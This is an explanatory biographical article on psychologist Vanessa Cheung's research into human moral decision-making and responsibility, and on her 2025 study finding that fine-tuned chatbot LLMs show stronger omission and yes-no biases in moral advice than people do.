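# Vanessa Cheung: research on moral decisions by people and by AI models

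## Vanessa Cheung's career and the questions she studies

Vanessa Cheung is a psychology researcher at University College London (UCL) who studies moral judgment and decision-making. Her best-known result comes from a 2025 paper with Maier and Lieder, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In it, they found that large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots, favour inaction in moral dilemmas more than people do, and that their advice can change when only the wording of a question changes.

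Most of her research is about people. She has studied when they follow a moral rule and when they weigh consequences instead, whether experience shifts that balance, and how they divide responsibility among several people who contribute to one outcome. The LLM study grew out of this work, when Cheung and her co-authors gave chatbots a set of dilemmas they had prepared for human participants.

### Training and collaborators

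The public record of Cheung's career is thin, and much of it is undated. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, published the week the PNAS study came out, 404 Media's reporter calls her a PhD student and places the study at UCL's Causal Cognition Lab. She has studied responsibility with David Lagnado, the psychologist who leads that lab. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) examined how people assign responsibility when one agent's act leads to another's. She and Lagnado also wrote a paper with three other researchers, which she reposted on her Bluesky profile, on how negative anecdotes reduce public support for a policy.

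The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, on its page *Vanessa Cheung*, lists her among the alumni of its Rationality Enhancement group in Tübingen, Germany, without dates or a role. The group, which the institute dates to 2018–2023, combined psychology with methods from computer science to help people make better decisions. The institute's record of one joint paper, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2024), *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making*, labels two of the three authors "Guest Scientist". One is Maier, and Lieder ran the group, so the other is almost certainly Cheung. A guest position would fit someone whose doctorate was at UCL.

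Falk Lieder and Maximilian Maier are her most frequent co-authors. Lieder is a cognitive scientist who helped develop resource-rational analysis, an approach that models people as making the best use of limited time and mental effort. He led the Tübingen group until June 2023 and joined the psychology department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in July 2023, according to the Rational Altruism Lab's *UCLA Members*. He now directs the lab at UCLA. Maier took his PhD in experimental psychology at UCL, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Max Maier*, and works on decision-making and applied statistics. He lists his current post as assistant professor at Warwick Business School.

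The three have written together on moral learning, on LLMs and on ways of measuring how people reach moral decisions. Cheung is listed first on the PNAS study, but she and Maier share first authorship. The publication list of Lieder's lab, which still gives the paper's earlier title, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, marks both their names with an asterisk to show joint first authorship. It does the same for Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, where Maier is listed first.

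The group working on moral learning has since grown to include Zahra Tahmasebi, a doctoral student in Lieder's lab, and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. They co-wrote *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) with Cheung, who is again a joint first author. Cushman's theory of moral decisions distinguishes between relying on a value that past experience has attached to a kind of act and working out what the act would lead to in the case at hand.

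Cheung's position in late 2026 is uncertain. A February 2026 copy of her Bluesky profile describes her as a "PhD student at UCL", and no later source shows that she has finished the doctorate or taken another post. That same month, a journal published Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, which presents a questionnaire on how people reach a particular decision. The paper lists affiliations with UCL, Warwick Business School, the Max Planck institute and UCLA. The Warwick affiliation matches Maier's job, so it is not evidence that Cheung has moved.

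### Rules, consequences and inaction

Psychologists often study moral decisions with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent a large harm by causing a smaller one. The most famous is the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander on a bridge over the track can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path, which will kill him.

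Refusing to push follows a moral rule, "do no harm", and Cheung and her co-authors call this choice the rule option. They use the term cost–benefit reasoning (CBR) when the bystander compares one death with five and pushes.

CBR covers only the foreseeable effects on the people directly involved, so in the paper on the scale, Cheung and colleagues do not equate it with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In reality, the man might miss the track or his body might not stop the trolley, and the push would then kill him without saving anyone. Even a push that worked could weaken the general norm against killing or make people afraid of footbridges. Someone who cared only about total well-being might therefore do better not to push him. Another reason is that most participants have no training in moral philosophy and are unlikely to reason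 explicitly from a named moral theory. The terms "rule option" and "CBR" describe how a person decides without implying which choice is right.

The footbridge case also doesn't separate two motives. Pushing is both the CBR option and the only physical action available, so a participant who stands still may be keeping to the rule or may simply prefer not to act. Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action that persists when the outcomes of the two are swapped. Cheung told 404 Media that it is "quite a well known phenomenon in moral psychology research".

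To tell the motives apart, researchers need a second kind of dilemma, in which following the rule requires action. Anita Körner and Roland Deutsch published a set in 2023 that includes both kinds, with some cases from real history. Maier, Cheung and Lieder revised these for their own experiments and later wrote six more. In one, a soldier in the Second World War must decide whether to go ahead with an attack that would probably harm civilians nearby but could shorten the war and save many more. Acting is the CBR option, as on the footbridge. In another, a surgeon has one donor heart. An older patient is next on the waiting list, but a younger patient further down has a better chance of survival. The proposed action is to follow the list, which is the rule option.

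Three imaginary participants, each with a single motive, would answer the pair like this:

| Motive | Wartime attack | Donor heart |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to moral rules | Does not attack | Follows the list |
| Relies on CBR | Attacks | Does not follow the list |
| Prefers inaction | Does not attack | Does not follow the list |

In the attack dilemma, a rule-follower and a person who prefers inaction give the same answer. In the heart dilemma, the person who prefers inaction gives the same answer as someone who relies on CBR. Together, the two dilemmas give each motive its own pattern of answers. The motives are harder to separate in practice, because people mix them and because "action" has a looser meaning in the heart dilemma than on the footbridge. A surgeon who passes over the older patient still performs a transplant. Inaction there means declining what the question proposes, so a dislike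 of acting is hard to distinguish from a reluctance to say yes.

### From human participants to language models

Cheung came to study LLMs through these dilemmas. By April 2023 she had co-written *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the moral learning paper. In that study, 387 people faced realistic dilemmas and saw how each of their decisions turned out. Between June and September of that year, she, Maier and Lieder recruited three more samples of about 300 people each for the questionnaire. They introduced the six new dilemmas in the August round, and participants rated them as clear and realistic.

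The first paper on LLMs, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, followed in 2024. Cheung, Maier and Lieder released it as a preprint, a paper shared before a journal accepts it. At that stage it had two studies of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers asked the models for advice in some prompts and told them to answer as if they were participants in an experiment in others.

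Two talks from 2024 show Cheung's work extending from human learning to LLMs. In June, the International Conference on Thinking met at the University of Milano-Bicocca in Milan (University of Milano-Bicocca, *10th International Conference on Thinking, ICT-2024*). The organisers had accepted an abstract on human learning, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), *Metacognitive learning shapes moral decision-making*, and the programme lists Cheung under 12 June (International Conference on Thinking, 2024, *ICT 2024*). A September seminar notice from the University of Hong Kong (2024) names Cheung and Maier. In their abstract, they first describe the learning experiments and then explain that they used the new scenarios to compare LLMs with people. Cheung also co-authored two presentations for meetings of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lieder, Maier and Cheung (2024), *Malleable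 morality*, and Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2024), *The moral two-step task*, but the speaker is not identified for either.

Maier gave two reasons for the turn to LLMs in an interview for Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. People increasingly ask LLMs to advise on moral decisions or even to make them, and some researchers have proposed using LLMs in place of human participants in psychology experiments. The abstract of the 2024 preprint, signed by all three authors, opens with the same two reasons. The second matters to Cheung's field because a model that replaces participants should respond to moral dilemmas much as they would. Cheung herself spoke to 404 Media about the results. She found the models' tendency to answer "no" surprising, since people do not share it, and wondered where it came from.

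Cheung and her co-authors had already begun to look for the source of the biases. On 11 December 2024 she announced that they had added a study to the preprint, and that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning for chatbot applications". Developers first train an LLM to predict text. The resulting pretrained model can continue a passage but does not yet behave like a chatbot. Developers then fine-tune it, often using people's ratings of its answers, to shape its behaviour, for example into that of a helpful assistant. Because Meta had released both pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, the researchers could give both the same dilemmas and check whether the biases were present before fine-tuning.

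The paper had grown from two studies to four by the time PNAS published it in June 2025. Cheung's next two journal articles with Maier and Lieder were again about people. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the moral learning paper in August 2025, more than two years after the first draft, and the article on the Decision Process Scale followed in February 2026.

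## Experiments on how people make moral decisions and assign responsibility

### Learning from how decisions turn out

Some people keep to moral rules where others rely on cost-benefit reasoning. Maier, Cheung and Lieder suspected that experience explains part of the difference. Someone who breaks a rule for the greater good and sees the decision turn out well may be more willing to do so again. They tested this in four online experiments with 2,328 participants, nearly all of them in the UK.

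Each participant faced 13 dilemmas adapted from Körner and Deutsch's set and read the outcome of each decision before moving on. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and the participant is halfway up a rope ladder to the deck. A man just below has frozen from fear or cold and is blocking the passengers behind him. If the participant pushes him off, he will probably die, but the others can climb up. Pushing is the CBR option and leaving him alone is the rule option.

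The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions. In the CBR Success condition, the CBR option always led to a good outcome overall and the rule option to a bad one. In the Rule Success condition it was the other way round. The ferry dilemma therefore had four possible endings:

| Choice | CBR Success | Rule Success |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | He dies and the other passengers escape | He brings the ladder down with him, and he and the other passengers die |
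| Do not push | He keeps blocking the ladder, and he and the other passengers die | He stumbles and falls to his death, and the other passengers escape |

The man dies in every version, so whether the outcome is good or bad depends only on what happens to the other passengers. Participants rated each outcome from −100 (extremely bad) to 100 (extremely good).

The pattern was hard to spot because eight dilemmas proposed the CBR option as the action and five proposed the rule option, so answering "yes" sometimes turned out well and sometimes badly in both conditions. When the researchers asked participants in Experiment 1 how they had used the outcomes, most of those who had taken them into account seemed unaware of the manipulation.

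Participants' choices still changed over the 13 dilemmas. Among the 387 participants in Experiment 1, the share choosing the CBR option in the CBR Success condition rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last. In the Rule Success condition it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The margins of error for the two Rule Success figures overlap, but the trend across all the dilemmas was statistically clear in both conditions. The CBR Success group also scored higher afterwards on a questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people to help a greater number.

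Participants' moral judgments changed less than their choices. Before each decision, participants rated how morally right the proposed action was, and in Experiment 2 these ratings did not change significantly in either condition. Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants took the question to be about the act itself, regardless of its consequences.

### Learning about strategies or about actions

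A participant who pushes the man and saves the other passengers could learn either that taking action works or that cost-benefit reasoning (CBR) works. The second lesson is about how to make decisions, and Maier and colleagues call this kind of learning metacognitive.

The two lessons can lead to opposite choices in the next dilemma. For example, a vet who uses animal experiments to develop vaccines is considering quitting. Quitting follows the moral rule because it avoids killing animals, but staying could save many more animals than the research harms. Someone who has learned that taking action works will quit, while someone who has learned that cost-benefit reasoning works will stay.

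The researchers described both kinds of learning with mathematical models. In one model of strategy learning, each strategy has a value, which stands for how well the person expects it to turn out. After each decision, the value of the strategy behind it changes:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome rating − old value)

The model divides the outcome rating by 100 to put it on a scale from −1 to 1. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, determines how much a single outcome changes the value.

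Suppose, with invented numbers, that the values of CBR and rule-following both start at 0.10 and the learning rate is 0.3. The participant pushes the man, the passengers escape, and the participant rates the outcome at 60, or 0.60. That is 0.50 better than expected, so the value of CBR rises by 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, to 0.25. The value of rule-following stays at 0.10.

A second formula turns the two values into the probability of using CBR next time:

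probability of CBR = e^(τ × CBR value) / (e^(τ × CBR value) + e^(τ × rule value))

Here τ sets how strongly the person favours the strategy with the higher value. If τ is 2, the probability of using CBR rises from 50% to about 57%. If the ladder had come down and the participant had rated the outcome at −80, the value of CBR would have dropped to −0.17 and the probability to about 37%.

For learning about actions, the researchers used the same formulas but replaced the two strategies with acting and not acting. They also built versions that estimate how likely a good outcome is from a running count of good and bad ones, ignoring how good or bad each one was. The counting versions fitted most participants better. The table combines both versions and shows the estimated share of participants whose choices each kind of learning explained best:

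| Experiment and condition | Strategies | Actions | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, CBR Success | 89.4% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 2, Rule Success | 27.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| 3, CBR Success | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 3, Rule Success | 35.8% | 60.8% | 3.4% |
| 4, CBR Success | 85.5% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 4, Rule Success | 41.9% | 53.5% | 4.6% |

The evidence that people learn to rely on a strategy is much stronger for cost-benefit reasoning (CBR) than for rules. In the Rule Success condition, not acting was the successful choice in eight of the 13 dilemmas. A participant who had learned only to say "no" would have chosen the rule option in those eight, so some of the shift towards rules may have been a shift towards inaction.

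Maier and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that CBR is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules. A participant who learns that telling the truth leads to good outcomes can apply little of that lesson to a dilemma about killing. They found no support for two other explanations. About half the participants chose the CBR option in the first dilemma, so there was no strong initial preference for rules, and the two groups found the task about equally realistic and engaging. Keeping the same rule across dilemmas would test their explanation directly.

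They also conclude from the small size of the "no learning" group that at most 5% of people would follow moral rules no matter how badly doing so had turned out. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 13 hypothetical choices per person in a task where one strategy never failed.

### Donations and a second, disguised study

If people learn about strategies, the effect should carry over to decisions unlike those in the task. In Experiment 2, participants divided £200 between two charities, 1Day Sooner and the Medical Research Foundation. 1Day Sooner campaigns for human challenge trials, which infect healthy volunteers with a virus to speed up vaccine development. The researchers treated giving to 1Day Sooner as the CBR option. The Medical Research Foundation funds conventional research. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision with real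 money.

The CBR Success group gave an average of £97.70 to 1Day Sooner, and the Rule Success group gave £86.73. The difference was barely statistically significant. Experiment 3 had more than twice as many participants and used three pairs of charities, but the effect on donations across the whole sample was not statistically significant.

The effect was much clearer among participants whose earlier choices pointed to strategy learning, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers identified these participants from choices they made after being randomly assigned to a condition, so the strategy learners in the two conditions may have differed in other ways.

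Another worry was that participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The team therefore split Experiment 4 into two studies that looked unrelated. Lieder's account on the recruitment site Prolific advertised a "Moral decision-making study" from UCLA, which contained the 13 dilemmas. Cheung's account advertised "Donation decisions" from UCL, which contained the donations and the questionnaires on moral views. Only people who had finished the first study could see the second, but they could not have known this.

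The final sample was 727 people, who took the second study an average of about two hours after the first. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of participants who said they had taken part in a study by the same experimenters before. Among strategy learners, the CBR Success group again gave more to the CBR charities and was more accepting of sacrificial harm. Demand effects are unlikely to explain this. Whether the learning lasts for days or weeks is still unknown.

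Maier and colleagues think the closest everyday counterpart to their task is learning from stories, in which characters make moral choices and experience the consequences. Cheung's paper on public policy, *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support*, also examines the influence of stories. She is its third author, alongside Amy Rodger, Greta Arancia Sanna, Nichola Raihani and Lagnado. In three experiments, 901 people in the UK read statistics, personal anecdotes or both about six policies, including a meat tax and 20 mph speed limits. Evidence that a policy worked did not significantly raise support for it, but anecdotes suggesting that it failed lowered support. Adding a favourable statistic sometimes softened this effect. BR-UK's account of the first experiment, *How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support*, gives the example of an anecdote claiming that rich people would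 pay their way out of energy quotas.

### Asking people how they decided

The learning experiments infer people's strategies from their choices, which works only when rules and CBR lead to different choices. In many real decisions they lead to the same one, so Cheung and colleagues developed the Decision Process Scale to let researchers ask people directly how they decided. Most earlier questionnaires measure general moral views or habits of thinking, while this one measures how people made a single decision.

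The scale has 12 questions, three for each of four subscales, and people answer each from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Entirely"):

| Subscale | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Rules | Avoiding breaking rules, avoiding breaking norms, relying on rules |
| CBR | Maximising everyone's happiness, choosing by expected consequences, picking the option with better consequences |
| Intuition | Relying on intuition, relying on emotions, trusting gut feeling |
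| Deliberation | Having a rational reason, considering expected consequences, weighing pros and cons |

Some of the wording is awkward because maximising everyone's happiness is close to a definition of utilitarianism, which Cheung and her co-authors otherwise carefully distinguish from CBR. The CBR and deliberation subscales also both include items about expected consequences.

To test the scale on a wide range of decisions, they used the six dilemmas they had written themselves: the wartime attack, the donor heart, "Torture", "Breaching Ethics", "Sweatshop" and "Prisoner". The proposed action is the CBR option in three of the dilemmas and the rule option in the other three.

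The researchers chose and grouped the questions with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of questions that people answer in similar ways. They first treated intuition and deliberation as opposite ends of one dimension, but that model fitted badly. Its error score was 0.172, and a common upper limit is 0.08. A model with two dimensions and the three best questions for each had an error score of 0.041. Rules and CBR also needed two dimensions, and data from a new sample of 300 people supported that structure.

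They then analysed all four subscales together, using answers from the 380 participants in Experiment 2 of the learning study. A four-dimension model fitted the answers better (error score 0.069) than a three-dimension model that merged cost-benefit reasoning with deliberation (0.098).

Cheung and colleagues conclude from these results that rules and CBR are "two independent dimensions" of a decision, but their data don't support the word "independent". The correlation between rules and CBR was −0.50. It would be close to −1 if they were opposite ends of one dimension, and close to 0 if they were independent. People who relied more on rules tended to rely less on CBR, though many did not fit the pattern. "Distinct but related" would be a better description. Intuition and deliberation were closer to independent, with a correlation of 0.11 in this sample and 0.02 in a later one.

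The link between rules and CBR could be weaker in everyday life, because the dilemmas deliberately set the two against each other. The 380 participants had also just completed 13 dilemmas in which one strategy always succeeded and the other always failed, which may have pushed their answers further apart. A correlation across people also cannot show whether one person could rely more on CBR without relying less on rules, as Cheung and colleagues suggest.

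People who relied more on rules reported relying less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31). This complicates dual-process theory, a common account of moral thinking associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, which links rule-following to quick emotional intuition and cost-benefit reasoning (CBR) to slower deliberation. CBR did correlate with deliberation (0.68), although overlap between the questions may explain some of this. Cheung and colleagues argue that consciously applying a rule is itself a form of reasoning, and note that Greene's theory allows for this.

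The rules and CBR subscales were also the best predictors of what people chose. Two established questionnaires, one on sacrificial harm and one on belief in fixed moral duties, each predicted choices when tested alone, but neither detectably improved predictions once the model included the new subscales. However, participants described their reasons after choosing, so the subscales did not forecast their choices. Someone who has just refused to break a rule may well say that rules mattered, even if something else led to the refusal.

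### Responsibility when one person acts through another

Cheung, Mengxuan Qiao and Lagnado also studied how people divide responsibility when one person tells another to do something harmful. Cheung and Qiao contributed equally, and Cheung is listed first. Earlier research had found that people usually see the cause closest to an outcome as the most important, but it had mostly looked at people who acted separately, or at a second person who did not know what was going on.

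In their story, loosely based on an English murder case, Adam hires Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies. Ninety UK participants rated each man from 0 to 100 on causal responsibility, blame and how severely he should be punished. They rated Ben higher on all three, with average causal responsibility ratings of 89.9 for Ben and 75.0 for Adam. Participants also gave Ben the larger share when they had to divide 100 points between the two men.

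The second study, with 99 participants, tested whether this was because Ben's act came last. In a new version, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down the stairs. Participants who read this version judged both men less responsible and less deserving of punishment than participants who read the original did, though not significantly less blameworthy. Their responsibility ratings for Adam and Ben did not differ significantly. But the difference between the two men's ratings also did not change significantly from one version to the other, so the study does not establish that the difference disappears when the death is further removed from the men's acts.

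Intention had a clearer effect. For the third study, the researchers wrote four versions of the story, in which Adam asks Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" the victim, and Ben either means to kill her or does so by accident. The 136 participants judged Adam more leniently than Ben only when Adam had not wanted her dead:

| What Adam wanted | Adam's responsibility | Ben's responsibility |
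|---|---|---|
| Veronica's death | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Only an attack | 80.3 | 95.4 |

Blame and punishment followed the same pattern, regardless of what Ben intended. Cheung and her co-authors compare this with a principle in criminal law. A free and informed act by a second person can break the causal chain between the first person and the harm, unless the first person could reasonably have foreseen it. Adam can foresee Veronica's death if he asks for a killing. Her death is harder to foresee if he asks only for a beating, and participants held him less responsible in that case. They still gave him a score of about 80, so they saw the causal chain as only weakened.

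All three studies used variations on one story that ended in a death. Many ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room to detect differences. The results might be different for less serious harms.

Cheung has since worked on obedience. In March 2025, a post she shared on Bluesky announced a preprint of hers on whether the main cause of harm is the person who orders it or the person who obeys. The answer could differ from the one in Adam and Ben's case, because someone under orders may be less free to refuse than a hired attacker.

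Lagnado has used the 2024 findings in research on AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a person who tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the person as more of a cause than the system (82 versus 62.2). Carro and Lagnado contrast this with the harsher judgments of Ben and suggest that people saw the AI system as less free than a human to depart from its instructions.

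## The 2025 study of moral advice from chatbots

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies for the PNAS paper. In the first three, they compared chatbots with a total of 1,250 people, and in the fourth they looked for the source of the biases they had found. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

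A model's advice should be judged by a different standard from the answers it gives when asked to respond as a participant. A model that imitates a participant fails if its answers differ from people's. An adviser can disagree with most people and still be right, so a fairer test of advice is whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Dolan says the biases appeared with both kinds of prompt.

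An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so a single reply is weak evidence of its general tendency. This variation did not cause the biases. Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that the effect of wording remained after hundreds of repetitions of each item.

### Study 1: dilemmas and collective action problems

In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans faced 22 problems. Thirteen were dilemmas that set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning (CBR). They included the rope ladder and vet dilemmas from the learning experiments, as well as dilemmas about assisted suicide, a ransom demand in the Sahara and the killing of a tyrant. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good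 of a group.

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants. This preference held whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following cannot explain this, because a model that only followed rules would endorse acting whenever a rule required it.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. They more often chose to donate money or help a competitor, for example. This looks like a point in their favour, but figures in 404 Media's report suggest a less flattering explanation. They show how often people and models chose the altruistic option in questions about helping others:

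| What the altruistic option required | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking action | About half the time | About half the time |
| Doing nothing | About half the time | 99.25% on average |

The models were no more altruistic than people when helping required action. They were more altruistic only when the altruistic choice was to leave things as they were. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the models would choose altruistically about 75% of the time and people about 50%. A reader who saw only those averages would conclude that the models cared more about others.

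404 Media does not say which study the 99.25% figure came from. It most likely came from Study 1, because the collective action problems in that study set self-interest against helping others. It could also have come from Study 3, since some of the everyday conflicts there were about helping too.

The example accompanying the article's figure is confusing. In it, you hate a job that helps many people, and the question is either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" With either question, staying is both the altruistic option and the inactive one. For altruism to require action, the situation would have to be different. For instance, you might enjoy a job that helps nobody and have an offer of one that helps many.

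Changing the question tests for a different bias than changing the situation does. When a question proposes an action, as in the donor-heart dilemma, answering "no" could reflect either a dislike of acting or a reluctance to say "yes".

### How to tell the two biases apart

404 Media's article also has a better example, about a roommate who needs help while you have an important call. With small changes, the example provides all the combinations needed to separate omission bias from yes-no bias.

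In the first situation, you are already on the call, and helping means leaving it. In the second, the call is about to start and you are sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. Each situation allows two questions, one in which "yes" means helping and one in which "no" does. The percentages below are invented and do not come from the study:

| Situation | Question | Answers "yes" | Chooses to help |
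|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | 35% | 35% |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | 45% | 55% |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | 15% | 85% |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | 65% | 65% |

This imaginary chatbot chooses to help an average of 45% of the time when helping requires action (the mean of 35% and 55%) and 75% of the time when helping requires inaction (the mean of 85% and 65%). Its omission bias is the difference, 30 percentage points. Each average includes one question where "yes" means helping and one where "no" does, so a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" cancels out.

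Yes-no bias is the difference between how often the chatbot helps when "yes" means helping and how often it helps when "no" does. Those rates are 50% (the average of 35% and 65%) and 70% (the average of 55% and 85%), a gap of 20 points in favour of "no". Any preference for inaction cancels out in this comparison. The average over all four questions, 60%, is the best estimate of how much the chatbot favours helping without either bias.

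An experiment with only the first and third questions would overstate omission bias, because both propose an action and so choosing inaction always means answering "no". Helping would rise from 35% to 85%, and a researcher might report an omission bias of 50 percentage points when 20 of them came from the wording.

Reversing the question shows that something irrelevant is affecting the answer, but it can't show what. Huang notes that when a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", the word "no" is also the last option. A model might answer "no" because it favors that word, favors the last option or tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

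### Study 2: the same dilemmas in different words

Study 2 applied this approach to the moral dilemmas, with 474 new participants. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some dilemmas, including those about assisted suicide, the ransom and the vet, had an original version and an "omission" version that swapped the outcomes of acting and not acting. Other changes reversed the question but left the physical action the same.

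It is less clear whether every dilemma appeared in all four combinations. Huang later built pairs of opposite questions for 20 items, nearly all from the study's materials. Only seven pairs could come entirely from those materials, so Huang wrote one question for each of the other 13. Some of the original questions may not have suited Huang's rules for wording, or the study's researchers may not have reversed every question.

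The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their decision or advice could reverse when the question was reworded, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

The yes-no bias is harder to defend than omission bias. No moral theory makes it right to leave a call because someone asked "Do you stay?" rather than "Do you leave?" But many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which gives them a reason to treat the two versions of a dilemma differently. The experiment cannot show that that belief is mistaken, but it does show that the models gave inaction more weight than the participants did.

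The sample size for Study 2 and the list of affected models both changed before publication. The 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives a sample of 490, while the abstract of the published paper gives 474. The published number is the one to use. Neither abstract explains the difference, which could reflect stricter exclusions or a new round of data collection. The sample for Study 1 was 285 in both versions.

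The preprint also names GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to say "no". The published abstract says that "most LLMs" had the bias in Study 2, so at least one model still did not. GPT-4o is the most likely candidate, although the abstract does not name it. Whichever model it was, it was not an exception in the next study.

The small number of dilemmas is a weakness. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, argue that the study used too few scenarios (13 pairs) and too few models to estimate reliably how biased each model is. They add that the dilemmas all involve conflicts between rules and consequences, while real moral conflicts are more varied. Their criticism fits Studies 1 and 2 well, but they don't count the everyday dilemmas that Cheung and her co-authors added in Study 3.

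### Study 3: everyday conflicts from Reddit

For Study 3, also preregistered, the researchers adapted posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The topics included roommates, pregnancy, a family dog and whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. These are much closer to what a person might ask a chatbot about than whether to kill a tyrant, a decision few people will ever face.

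The researchers gave the dilemmas to the models and to 491 people, and both biases appeared again in the models. 404 Media reported figures for the yes-no bias alongside its description of the Reddit scenarios, so they belong to this study. Reversing the question produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" in people. In the four models, including GPT-4o, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The least affected model had about twice the human gap, and the most affected had about seven times as much.

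The figures don't fully support the claim that people do not have this bias. Without a margin of error, it is impossible to tell whether the small gap of 4.6 points reflects a real tendency or chance. It is safer to conclude that wording affected the models much more than it affected people.

The meaning of the models' "no" depends on what the researchers asked. 404 Media summarises the pairs of questions as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", using the forum's abbreviation for its name. Answering "no" to both would tell users that they had done nothing wrong whatever they chose, which could be a kind of flattery. But in the article's roommate example, the questions are whether to leave the call and whether to stay on it. Answering "no" to both of those rejects both options and reassures nobody, so flattery could not explain it. Study 2 had also already found the bias in dilemmas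 that did not come from the forum.

The study is more relevant to chatbot users because it used everyday conflicts, but it measured only the chatbots' advice. Maier told Dolan that he and his colleagues had not examined how people react to it. Someone who asks about a roommate may ignore the answer, rephrase the question or have already decided what to do.

### Study 4: where the biases come from

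Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot version and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur's training data as about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*.

The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained model and Centaur did not.

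Comparing the three versions helps show where the biases came from, because all three share the same initial training. If the biases came directly from the text that Llama 3.1 learned from, the pretrained model should have had them too. Including Centaur helps test whether any further training would produce them, since it was trained extensively after that stage, but for a different goal: predicting what people in experiments would do.

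Maier told Dolan it was paradoxical that the biases came from efforts to make a model behave well. He explained them by the common practice of fine-tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rater sees only one wording of a question, so "No, stay on the call" may seem sensible, as may "No, go and help" in reply to the opposite question. Only someone who compares the two answers would notice the contradiction. The paper itself argues that the intuitions of ordinary people and of developers can be a poor guide to building moral AI.

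This account is plausible, but Study 4 did not test it. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot usually involves several steps, such as training on examples of good answers, training on people's ratings and training to refuse harmful requests. The study compared the model before and after the whole process, so any of these steps could have caused the biases. Testing the model after each step would show when they first appear.

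The pretrained model's result also has more than one possible explanation. Without chatbot training, the model may choose between "yes" and "no" almost at random, which would show neither bias nor sound moral judgment. Huang describes a similar problem with a small Nvidia model that rated almost every dilemma near the middle of the scale. Its ratings were fairly consistent across wordings, largely because it barely distinguished between dilemmas. Ruling this out for Llama 3.1 would require knowing whether the pretrained model's answers varied sensibly between dilemmas.

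Centaur is less open to that objection, because it was trained to choose answers as people do. But its lack of a strong yes-no bias is then unsurprising, since it learned from people, who have little or none. Its result shows that fine-tuning can leave a model without strong biases, but not that chatbot training in particular creates them. Schröder and colleagues also caution against treating LLMs, including Centaur, as simulations of human psychology.

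The largest gap in the evidence is that the three models compared all belong to one family. The researchers could not repeat the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the pretrained versions. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are all fine-tuned chatbots and showed similar biases in Study 3, which fits the explanation that fine-tuning causes the biases. But the result would also fit if some of them had picked up the biases before fine-tuning.

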